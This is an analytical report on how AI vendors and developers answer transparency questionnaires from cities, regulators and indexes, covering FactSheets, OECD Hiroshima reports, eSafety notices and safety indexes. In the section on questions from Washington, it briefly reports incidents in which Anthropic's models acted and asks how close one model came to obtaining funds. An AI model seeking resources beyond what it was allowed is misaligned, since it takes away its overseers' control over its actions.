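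An earlier template, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with an example of a fuller answer, a form completed by a fictitious company that sells software for classifying sounds. The company names the dataset, says how it divided the data between training and testing, gives three performance scores and admits that nobody has evaluated one likely source of bias. The form has flaws, including the placeholder "X,Y,Z conditions" and, for no obvious reason, a mention of the product's effect on "transit performance". But the technical part, which the coalition took from an IBM sample, is more candid than nearly everything in the study.

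### A sales document and a risk assessment

The interviews suggest that many vendors and officials had different ideas of what the FactSheet was for. The coalition wanted "evidence that the system fits our needs and is safe to implement". Officials who took that view asked about training data, bias, and whether a product would go on learning from the city's own records. Vendors often saw the form as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and another wanted more room to show how it differed from competitors. They had some reason to, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry that works as a marketplace, and a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a small company.

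The two sides were closer than this suggests. Most of the vendors said they would welcome more rigorous evaluation because it would help good products stand out. Some officials had little interest in technical detail. A finance specialist at a city of more than 20,000 people did not care about the programming and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" People on both sides also said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret a detailed answer. A vendor that carefully describes its tests may therefore gain nothing over a rival that only writes "high accuracy." Agencies that cannot tell a good answer from a poor one, or do not try, put little pressure on vendors to disclose, much like the trusting customers who weaken unraveling.

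### Public records and the vendor's edge

Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers. In the United States, members of the public, including business rivals, can request many government documents under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and similar state laws. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues, adding that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Small firms without legal staff worried most. The concern applied to written communication with agencies in general, so an official's promise to keep a form out of the registry would not have removed it.

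How justified the fear is depends on the state and the document. Public records laws usually protect trade secrets. According to a Florida Senate analysis, trade secrets held by an agency in that state are confidential and exempt from disclosure. The exemption was due to lapse on 2 October 2026 unless the legislature renewed it, which the bill under analysis would do. Critics think such exemptions protect companies too well. The Contrarian's *Artificial intelligence and government secrecy* calls them "basically a blank check", because officials without expertise in an industry rely on companies to identify their own secrets. Kim and Kesari mention an Idaho agency that refused to reveal its own formula for allocating benefits, claiming that the formula was a vendor's trade secret.

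So vendors probably have more legal protection than some of them believe. But a company with ten employees may not know how to claim an exemption, or may not trust a city clerk to apply it, and writing less is cheaper than hiring a lawyer.

Vendors in the study said they would be afraid to reveal their prompts (the instructions they give to a model), their internal rules of thumb and their ways of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job. "That's our edge," said one. For a company that has built a product on somebody else's model, these methods may be most of what it owns, so it has a real reason to keep them secret.

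The need to protect proprietary methods explains the vague answers about training better than it explains the missing test results. A competitor who learns that a chatbot answers 79.5% of questions precisely learns almost nothing about how to build it. A vendor might still give no figure because the result is low, because rivals would quote it in their own bids, or because the vendor has no result to report. These reasons have little to do with protecting methods, but a vendor could call the information "proprietary" in each case.

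Kuehnert and colleagues had both public and restricted forms, and comparing them could have shown how much publicity matters, but they give only combined scores. In January 2024, a working group of the GovAI Coalition had already planned a more private channel, a registry with an agency-only view where officials could see how open each vendor was and read about other agencies' experiences.

### Vendors who cannot know the answer

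Many vendors build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. They pay to use it through a programming interface and add their own instructions, data and screens. They usually can't say what text the model was trained on or under what licences, because the company that trained it hasn't told them. Those interviewed said vendors were unable, rather than unwilling, to provide this information.

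The public documentation of the underlying models doesn't help much. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards (short descriptions that accompany a model) from the sharing platform Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. A vendor that wants to copy an answer from its supplier's documents may have trouble finding the right section, and there may not be one.

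Unwillingness and inability need different remedies. If a vendor is unwilling to share information, the buyer can offer confidentiality or threaten to buy elsewhere. A vendor that doesn't have the information will respond to the same threat by guessing or leaving the answer blank, so the buyer would do better to ask the company that trained the model. Some vendors suggested adding a list of common foundation models to the form so that they could tick the one they use, since "everyone is using GPT". Their answers would also show agencies which few companies to approach together.

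Vendors are sometimes unable to answer because of their own choices, though. A vendor that has never tested its product for bias cannot report the result, but it could run the test. It could also pick a supplier that publishes more. A vendor that builds on another company's model can still measure how well the finished product works. For example, a firm that sells a chatbot for parking rules can write 200 questions about parking and count the wrong answers without knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Some vendors objected that performance depends on the customer's data and on how people phrase their requests. That is true, but it is a reason to describe the test conditions along with the score. The supply chain therefore explains some of the missing information about training data but very little of the missing information about performance.

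One company's form can contain both problems. Wordly's *AI FactSheet*, which San José has published, describes a service that transcribes and translates live speech. It may or may not be among the 39 in the study. On training data, the company says it uses "models trained by third parties on data they collect", and it probably can't say much more. On test data, it says it uses "proprietary data sets", which it owns or controls and could describe if it wanted to.

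Wordly reports that its word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, is generally below 10% for most languages and below 5% for the five most common. At 150 spoken words a minute, a 5% rate would mean seven or eight mistakes a minute. For translation, the company gives only the labels "good" and "excellent".

Another question on the form is whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias, accuracy or unequal effects, and whether the city can see the study. Wordly answers that bias affecting accuracy or reliability is, in general, "not present in the type of models used". Elsewhere on the form, the company acknowledges a bias toward masculine pronouns when the software translates from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it. An official who reads the whole form learns about this bias but not whether anyone has studied it.

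It is unknown how many of the 22 lowest marks for training data came from each cause, because Kuehnert and colleagues do not match individual interviews to individual forms and decline to infer a vendor's intentions from its text. Other questionnaires make the distinction easier to see. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) asks vendors for copies of their agreements to share or license data, or an explanation of why they are unavailable. A vendor can still give a false explanation, but it can no longer leave the item blank without giving a reason. Officials using the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* record separately whether the vendor supplied each item and whether it was adequate, so they could mark an answer of "high accuracy" as supplied but inadequate.

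### Conversation or condition of sale

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that forms like this work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. They advise agencies not to rely on a FactSheet for rigorous technical evaluation, and they advise the coalition not to certify products based on a FactSheet alone. Officials can use an answer that lacks detail to decide what to ask next. For example, if a vendor says that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. Ravit Dotan, a co-author of the paper, goes further in TechBetter's *New research*, suggesting that a form be judged by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation.

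The conclusion that agencies can't use the forms to rank products is well supported, since more than half contain no performance results and none of the reported results comes from a public dataset. There is much less evidence that the forms help start conversations in which vendors share more. One privacy specialist at a city agency recalled a vendor that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that the question was not a trap. A vendor said that sharing more had led to more business with state and local government. These accounts are plausible, but the researchers did not follow a set of vendors to see whether later conversations produced the missing numbers. They also partnered with the coalition's leadership and volunteered at its meetings, which may have made them more inclined to look for a use for the form.

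Conversation has its own drawbacks. It takes time and expertise, which small agencies lack. What a vendor tells one city by phone doesn't help the next city, and vendors may prefer the phone for that reason. There may also be legal limits. In a Q&A from the GovAI Coalition, Portland staff reported advice that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of laws on transparency and fairness to bidders. The coalition replied that it had heard everything from "no legal issues" to "this cannot be done", and that much depended on what an agency asks and how it gets the information. Private talks with one bidder seem likely to raise the same concern.

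Kim and Kesari want states to require a completed fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract. They argue that a government has most of its bargaining power before it signs. In one dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts, the average term was seven years, and information that a vendor first shares in the second year comes too late to affect the purchase. They point to Michigan, where a fraud-detection system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people between 2013 and 2015. They say the contract had no meaningful provision for bias testing or an independent audit of performance.

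Their proposal would put pressure on unwilling vendors, but it would not help a vendor learn what its supplier keeps secret. It could also increase the number of forms without improving their quality. Polsky and Doty explain that the coalition already offers standard contract terms that require a vendor to keep its FactSheet accurate. These terms would give an agency a remedy against a false error rate, but they would be of little use against "high accuracy", which is too vague for anyone to prove false. To make the condition work, a state would have to specify the number it wants and the test that produces it. Kim and Kesari partly accept this, since they also want testing before a high-risk system goes into use or a contract comes up for renewal.

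A buyer that can measure a product itself depends less on the vendor's willingness to answer questions. The City of San José's *AI system review* covers a Google translation tool that the city had trained further for residents' requests about problems such as potholes and dumped rubbish. The entry on the best conditions for the system reads "No specific documentation provided", followed by what the city could infer. But the city could check accuracy through Google's platform, so the review gives a score for each direction of translation, ranging from 34 for Vietnamese into English to 74 for English into Vietnamese. On this scale, 30 to 40 means "understandable to good". The city approved the tool and recommended improving the Vietnamese-to-English translations. According to a footnote, Google strongly discourages comparing these scores across languages, so the gap between 34 and 74 may exaggerate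 the difference in quality.

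## How AI companies answered governments and regulators

Governments have mostly had to ask developers how they protect their models, whereas a city that distrusts a vendor's FactSheet can test the chatbot or buy a different one. Since 2023, British, Australian and international officials have each sent a single set of questions to several technology companies. Some of these companies were far larger than the vendors who filled in the FactSheet and had legal and policy staff, but their answers had many of the same gaps.

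| Who asked | Legal force | Subject | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | None | AI safety policies | All six companies |
| OECD, on behalf of the G7, from 2025 | None | 39 questions on managing the risks of AI | 25 organisations in the first year |
| eSafety, October 2025 | Online Safety Act 2021 | How four AI companion services protected children | All four |
| eSafety, February 2023 | Same Act | 31 questions to Twitter on child sexual abuse material | X Corp, on time but with gaps |
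| eSafety, March 2024 | Same Act | Terrorist and child sexual abuse material on Telegram | Telegram, five months late |

### Britain's request before the Bletchley summit

On 27 October 2023, six companies published their safety policies at the British government's request, days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government released a list of 42 recommended practices the same day, so the companies may have written their policies without seeing the final list.

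Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then graded the policies against the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it did not meet. Anthropic got 82% of the possible 84 points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only the larger gaps are meaningful, since OpenAI was one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

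Companies lost points for different reasons. Amazon wrote less than the others and did not commit to outside audits, though it described the physical security of its data centres well. Meta scored poorly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse. It favours publishing its weights, so its score partly reflects a disagreement about what a developer should do, as well as what it told the government. Microsoft had no policy of its own on what to do as models become more capable, and referred to an unfinished OpenAI policy.

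Anthropic lost most of its points on training data. The government wanted to know about all the data that goes into a model, but Anthropic seems to have thought the government meant only user data, so it said nothing about how it collected or audited the rest.

All six companies satisfied the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but the researchers suspected it was too vague. None satisfied the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. Only Anthropic had published a policy on increasingly capable models, though such safety frameworks have since become common.

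### The Hiroshima reports

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. It later asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the G7's voluntary code of conduct. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Its 39 questions cover subjects such as risk assessment, security, incidents and safety research, and the OECD publishes each answer under the company's name.

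OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced that nineteen organisations had filed reports in the first round. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies and a Korean school. Amazon had pledged to join that round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, but filed six months late. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's list still had no report from Meta or from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. By then, nine of the first 25 filers, including Amazon, had not filed again, although the OECD asks for a report every year. In May, the OECD (2026) had named Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the companies that had promised to complete a new version of the form.

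The reports are hard to compare. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 and found that 13 described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models and one concentrated on models. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Companies described their red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also failed to separate current practices from planned ones.

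The first question is how the organisation defines and classifies the risks of AI. OpenAI explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it tracks several categories of risk, scores its models on each, and requires safeguards for a model that scores "High". In its report of the same name, Anthropic refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Anthropic refers readers to another page in 36 of its 39 answers.

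Anthropic's report is ten pages long and Microsoft's is 60, according to the list compiled by Bogen and colleagues, but page count is a poor measure of how much each company discloses. Anthropic's report links to its website, which might well contain more than Microsoft's 60 pages. However, readers have to search the website for the relevant passage, and Anthropic can change the page after filing, so they can't rely on the link to find out what the company said in April 2025.

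Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than their resources allowed and preferred to point to their own documents. This fits the theory that companies with more to lose disclose less. A more mundane explanation is that linking to an existing document saves work, and small companies have fewer documents to link to.

The form also made it easy to give uninformative answers. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has a yes-or-no box for whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks. Anthropic answered "yes", which is complete but gives readers almost no information. Another single question covers risk metrics, channels for reporting faults and rewards for people who find them. The OECD forbids filers to include confidential or proprietary information, so a company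 that follows the rules has to leave some things out.

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the OECD's analysis of 20 reports, acknowledges that their comparability is "sometimes limited". The analysis found that companies with consumer products tend to publish documents about their models, whereas those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Several participants said the exercise had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. They strongly objected to ranking the reports, because this could penalise honest companies and discourage companies from taking part.

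A company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But Bogen and colleagues observe that companies with better practices gain little by reporting if readers can't tell which ones they are. Sara Hooker, then a vice president at the AI developer Cohere, saw value in standard questions. She told a Paris summit that Cohere's response to an earlier set of voluntary commitments had centred on privacy, security and languages, while other companies concentrated on long-term risks (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*).

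Version 2.0 of the form, launched in May 2026, has different questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use them. This should lead to fewer "not applicable" answers. The rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* required staff to check that every question had an answer and every link worked, but not whether the answers were true or informative.

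### Australia's notices to AI companion services

The notices that eSafety issued on 16 October 2025 were much more specific. They went to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, and covered July to September. eSafety asked how the companies protected children from pornography, including sexually explicit chats, and from material that encourages self-harm. It also asked how they prevented the creation of child sexual abuse material, and about their age checks, staff, training data, red-teaming, and filters on what users type and what models produce. eSafety warned that a company that failed to comply could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

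All four companies answered, and much of what they disclosed was unflattering. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, none had robust age checks. Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Chub AI did not filter its models' output, and relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. It had red-teamed some of them but changed nothing as a result. When Nomi's users repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material, the company suspended them for seven days.

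The weakest answers concerned how well the filters worked. eSafety asked for each tool's error rate, which it defined as the percentage of the tool's predictions that are wrong. Chub AI did not have this figure for any tool. Nomi had once had it for some tools but no longer recorded it. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate and it measured precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags.

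Character.AI's objection is reasonable, because an error rate can be misleading when harmful messages are rare. Suppose users send a million messages, of which 1,000 are about self-harm. A filter that never flags anything makes 1,000 mistakes, so its error rate is 0.1%. A second filter catches 900 of the harmful messages but also flags 2,000 harmless ones. It makes 2,100 mistakes, an error rate of 0.21%, so the useless filter looks better. Recall, the share of harmful messages a filter catches, is 0% for the first filter and 90% for the second. But eSafety's published summary has no figures for Character.AI's precision or recall either.

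Some companies lacked information because they used other companies' models. Chub AI used only models that others had already trained and adapted, and its answer about training data covered only the later adaptation. Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and apply the safeguards. eSafety accepts that a company may not know how someone else trained a model, but notes that the company can still filter the model's inputs and outputs.

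eSafety did not test the companies' claims, and it withheld some sensitive information from the public. Its summary is also inconsistent in places. In one passage, Nomi fails to check for self-harm in the output of 17% of its models, but in the description of a chart the company *does* check 17% and fails to check 83%. eSafety also criticises Chai for not directing users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, yet it quotes Chai as saying that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Readers would need the original answers to know which is right.

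### Why the complaint figures do not compare

eSafety asked how many reports of harmful material, from users or anyone else, each company had confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service. The companies gave these worldwide figures for the three months:

| Company | Pornography | Child sexual abuse material | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
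| Chub AI | Not mentioned in its terms | 47 | Not mentioned in its terms |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Chub AI had no terms covering pornography, so complaints about it could not count as breaches. If two companies each received 500 complaints about explicit chats, one that banned pornography and confirmed 400 of the complaints would report 400 breaches, while one with no rule against it would report none. A parent comparing the figures might choose the second service, although it reported no breaches only because it had no such rule.

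The figures are hard to interpret even when two companies have similar rules. Character.AI confirmed about six times as many reports of pornography as Chai, but about 190 times as many reports of child sexual abuse material. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, 5% had used Character.AI and 1% had used Chai. If their worldwide audiences differ by a similar ratio, audience size could explain most of the gap for pornography but very little of the gap for abuse material. Chai might have less abuse material, a worse system for reporting it, or too few moderators to confirm the reports. All 47 of Chub AI's reports came from "trusted flaggers", people or organisations with expertise in harmful content, and all were about drawings.

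eSafety could have avoided part of this problem. Its notices already defined pornography, self-harm material and child sexual abuse material, so it could have asked for every complaint that fell within those definitions, whatever the company's terms said. It would also have needed the number of users, to turn the counts into rates.

The staff figures have a similar flaw because the companies counted staff differently. Character.AI reported 37 people working on trust and safety, including engineers who spent at least half their time on it. Chai reported 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it, which was too little to meet Character.AI's threshold. Nomi had seven employees who shared the work but reported zero because nobody was dedicated to it.

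### Missing and late answers

eSafety has pursued two social media companies over their responses to earlier notices. The first case began in February 2023, when it sent Twitter 31 questions about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later. X Corp replied on the due date, 29 March, but eSafety considered various answers "absent, incomplete or inaccurate", as Lawyers Weekly's *X Corp fails to toss eSafety's $610k penalty* reports.

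X Corp later admitted that it had left five of eSafety's questions or sub-questions blank and only partly answered 25 more, although it could have answered more fully (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, Wheelahan, 2026). eSafety wrote to X Corp on 6 April 2023 listing the gaps, and the company supplied the missing information in response on 5 May.

In September 2023 eSafety gave X Corp an infringement notice for A$610,500, which eSafety says the company did not pay. X Corp argued that it had not inherited Twitter's duty to answer, and lost. In May 2026 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$650,000, which both sides had agreed to and which was close to the maximum of A$687,500. X Corp also had to pay A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Excluding its own legal fees, it owed A$139,500 more than the original notice had required.

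The law requires a company to answer only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". Wheelahan pointed out that X Corp's admission had avoided a potentially long argument between the parties about what it was capable of. In mitigation, both sides told the court that this was the first such notice to Twitter and that answering it took significant time and resources, partly because of how the company stored its data. Some of the blanks may therefore have come from poor record-keeping or lack of effort rather than a wish to hide something.

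Telegram, a messaging service, received its notice in March 2024. Other platforms met the deadline of 6 May, but Telegram did not answer until 13 October, according to eSafety's *Australia takes enforcement action against Telegram for serious delay*. eSafety gave it an infringement notice for A$957,780. Telegram did not pay and went to court, arguing that it was not the "provider" of its own app and that eSafety had not properly given it the notice. It later dropped the case, and eSafety said it was considering how to enforce the notice.

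### Questions from Washington

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent demands for information to Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in 2026. Federal law generally keeps companies' responses in such investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them.

More is public about an exchange between Anthropic and Greg Casar, a member of Congress who asked the company about security incidents in August 2026. A member of Congress acting alone cannot compel a company to answer. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions that it said Anthropic had "failed to fully answer". Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and identified three incidents, but Casar still wanted to know which models, kinds of test and dates the review covered. Without these details, nobody can tell whether three is a high number or whether there were incidents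 outside the review. He also asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds.

### Eight kinds of incomplete answer

The exchanges with governments include at least eight kinds of incomplete answer. They call for different responses from whoever sent the questions.

| Kind of answer | Example | What the questioner could do |
|---|---|---|
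| Blank | X Corp left five questions or sub-questions empty | List the gaps and set a new deadline |
| Generic | Character.AI said its work did "align with the underlying principles" of safety frameworks that it did not report using | Ask which steps it follows |
| Off the question | eSafety asked how Nomi detected known abuse images in users' prompts, and Nomi said it did not train its models on images | Ask first for a yes or no |
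| Different definition | Anthropic took a British question about data to mean users' data | Define the term on the form |
| Different period | eSafety asked about July to September 2025, and Nomi included an instruction that it had added to its chatbots later | Ask for the date of each measure |
| Unknown to the company | Chub AI had no error rate for any of its tools | Require the company to measure it |
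| Withheld as confidential | The Federal Court sealed X Corp's answers to eSafety | Publish a summary |
| Link instead of an answer | Anthropic referred readers elsewhere in 36 of its 39 Hiroshima answers | Ask for the text itself |

Companies sometimes give incomplete answers for reasons other than trying to look good. Anthropic lost points by reading the British question narrowly, and Nomi could have claimed a few safety staff by counting people who split their time between safety and other work. Generic answers are more suspicious when the questioner has asked for specifics. For example, when the Brennan Center, a private institute, asked companies to address their promises by number, Amazon's Schrantz (2025) replied in general prose, while Google went through a list of promises one by one.

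Conditional promises are a common generic answer. A developer that writes that it "may decide" to share information with governments, for example, can keep that promise without sharing anything. Hersey reports that Lisa Soder, a policy researcher, complained at the Paris summit about developers who write this.

When a company asks for confidentiality, the regulator may still have the full answer even though the public does not. X Corp told the court that outsiders could use its answers to get round its defences, and Wheelahan agreed that publication might help people evade the systems that detect abuse material. But X Corp had also left gaps in the answers it gave eSafety in confidence, which fear of publicity cannot fully explain.

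### What legal compulsion changed

Compulsion brought in companies that might never have volunteered. Australia's eSafety regulator chose the four AI companion services and got answers from all of them, including one with seven employees. Reporting to the OECD is voluntary, and Meta and xAI have not taken part. The answers to eSafety also contained far more bad news than the reports to the OECD. Chub AI, for example, told eSafety that it had no safety staff, which a company would be very unlikely to disclose in a public report it had filed to build trust.

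The wording of the questions must explain some of this difference. eSafety asked for numbers and for the tools each company used on each model, whereas many of the Hiroshima questions are about whether an organisation has a practice at all. Nobody has sent the same questions to similar companies with and without a legal threat, so there is no way to separate the effect of the law from that of better questions.

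Legal demands did little to obtain information that companies had never recorded. A company that does not measure its filter's error rate can truthfully say that it has no figure, and Australian law requires it to provide only the information it is capable of providing. Polinsky and Shavell's theory suggests that compulsory disclosure might even encourage companies not to measure. There is no evidence that this happened here, since Nomi had stopped recording some of its error rates before eSafety asked for them.

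Several companies changed their services around the time of the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for those under 18. Nomi promised further age checks, and Chai ended free access to its chatbots in Australia. eSafety presents these changes as positive developments since the notices. However, new rules on age-restricted material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, took effect on 9 March 2026. Chai's statement that it no longer offered free access is dated the day before, so the new rules may have influenced Chai more than eSafety's questions did.

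Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, 15 days before eSafety sent its notices, according to eSafety's findings. The notice therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal, although eSafety's press release lists it among the changes since the companies received their notices in October. Earlier contact with eSafety or the approaching rules might have caused it. Before it left, Chub AI told Australians who searched for some of its companions that the law restricted the content in their country, and added "Please use a VPN" (software that can hide a user's location).

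## What independent surveys and scorecards found

Non-profit organisations and universities also send questions to AI companies. They cannot fine a company for not answering, as eSafety can, or switch to another supplier, as a city can. They can only publish each company's answers and note which questions it left blank. But they ask many companies the same questions and repeat them in each edition, which few officials have done.

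### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that has long campaigned about catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and emailed the companies a 35-question survey to fill the gaps. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including information sharing. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

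The grades therefore depend a good deal on the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several graders share the institute's worries about advanced AI. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also made some slips, such as giving OpenAI's overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text.

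The Future of Life Institute surveys AI companies for its safety index. Only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) returned the survey for the July 2025 edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in the December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta answered for the first time in 2026, when xAI dropped out. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little interest at first and that more than half now took part. "It shows that they care," he said. But the number taking part did not grow between December 2025, when five of eight companies answered, and July 2026, when five of nine did.

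| Company | Returned survey, December 2025 | Returned survey, July 2026 | Information-sharing grade, December 2025 | Information-sharing grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | B- |
| Meta | No | Yes | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | C- | D |
| xAI | Yes | No | C | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D+ | D |
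| DeepSeek | No | No | C- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | No | Not graded | D- |

### Would the company tell the authorities?

In its survey, the institute asked whether a company has a formal, written policy that requires it to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to release under the company's own rules, even if it never releases the model. Without such a policy, a government might not learn that the model exists.

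| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No policy | No policy | No policy |
| xAI | No policy | No policy | Survey not returned |
| Z.ai | Must tell a regulator | Must tell a regulator | Must tell a regulator |
| Anthropic | Survey not returned | Tells the US government if a model needs safeguards at the third level of Anthropic's scale or above | Blank |
| Google DeepMind | Survey not returned | Blank | Would "aim to share" information |
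| Meta | Survey not returned | Survey not returned | Blank |

OpenAI gave the clearest answer, though an unflattering one. The answer covers only OpenAI's own policy, and governments will learn more than that because California's SB 53 already requires some reports on incidents and internal use.

Google DeepMind's survey answer was blank in December 2025, but the company had already said in its safety framework that if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would make AI safer. The Future of Life Institute had found that sentence without the company's help and included it in the evidence for the graders. By July 2026 Google DeepMind had copied the sentence into its survey answer, leaving the policy as loose as before.

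Anthropic's answer changed in the opposite direction, from specific to blank. In late 2025, Anthropic promised in its safety framework to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the second level of its scale. The institute's 2026 evidence cites Anthropic's procedures for reporting incidents under California and EU law, which cover a different kind of event, and does not mention the promise. Anthropic had rewritten its framework in February 2026, so it may have dropped the promise, or someone may have skipped the question.

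Z.ai's answer is the strongest in the table, but it is hard to interpret because the question is about a threshold in the company's own safety framework, and the institute could not find a published framework from Z.ai. The company may have been thinking of a 2023 Chinese rule that requires generative AI providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. The institute notes that this rule is not directly about catastrophic risks.

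Companies also share some information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had "successfully shared" such information. It did not say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident it covered, so outsiders cannot tell which members contribute often and which have contributed nothing.

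### The same question, a year later

The Future of Life Institute repeats its survey questions, so readers can compare a company's answers across editions and find inconsistencies that a single edition would not show. In July 2025 Z.ai told the institute that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it. A year later it chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Z.ai was also asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) safe and controllable. It answered first that it had an internal plan, then that it was still working on one, and then again that it had an internal plan. A new employee filling in the form could explain these differences as well as a change of policy could.

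The question about the number of safety staff had a similar history. Z.ai refused to answer it in July 2025, calling the matter "company confidential". It reported 20 to 30 people across three teams that December, and "10+" in one "Safety Center" in July 2026. xAI was more open at first, reporting in July 2025 that three people worked on AI safety research and one on product safety. It gave no figure in December and did not return the survey in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams or described their work but never gave the headcount the institute had asked for.

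At least one published answer is probably a clerical error. The institute asked companies whether they had released the same model version they tested. OpenAI's answer for July 2026 discusses "3.1 Pro", a Google model, in the same words as Google DeepMind's answer.

### Does answering improve the grade?

The companies that answered the survey in July 2026 averaged 2.2 points for information sharing, counting an A as 4 and a D as 1, while the others averaged 0.85. Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, which could by itself raise a company's grade. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for nearly all of the gap. Among the other six companies, the two that answered averaged 1.15, compared with 0.85 for the four that didn't.

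Changes over time also suggest that answering the survey has at most a small effect on a company's grade. Meta's grade rose from D- to D+ when it started answering, but Google DeepMind's rose slightly more although it answered both times. xAI's grade fell by a full point when it stopped answering, but so did the grade of DeepSeek, which answered neither survey. Z.ai returned every survey and got the same D as xAI and Alibaba Cloud. The panel also changed between the editions, which could have moved any of these grades. In the earlier July 2025 edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind finished in the top three without returning the survey.

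An honest answer can count against a company because it gives reviewers something more specific to criticise than a blank one. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their safety tests only after many of its own teams were using the model. The reviewers treated this as a weakness, and the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins.

The information-sharing grade also covers things that have little to do with safety-critical information. Its ten indicators include whether anyone from the company signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, and how the company lobbies on AI laws. Graders criticised OpenAI for its changing positions on state laws. They gave xAI a D even though it publishes the system prompts (standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for Grok, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't publish theirs. xAI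 began publishing the prompts after two embarrassing incidents in 2025, which it blamed on unauthorised changes to them. As the economic models would predict, the company disclosed more once outsiders had already seen the problem.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a project by university researchers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from the water used in training to policies for protecting whistleblowers. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025 and left the project.) Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. A company that lacked a piece of information still got the point if it said so and named the company that had it. This rule distinguishes vendors that cannot answer from those that refuse to, which the FactSheet did not do.

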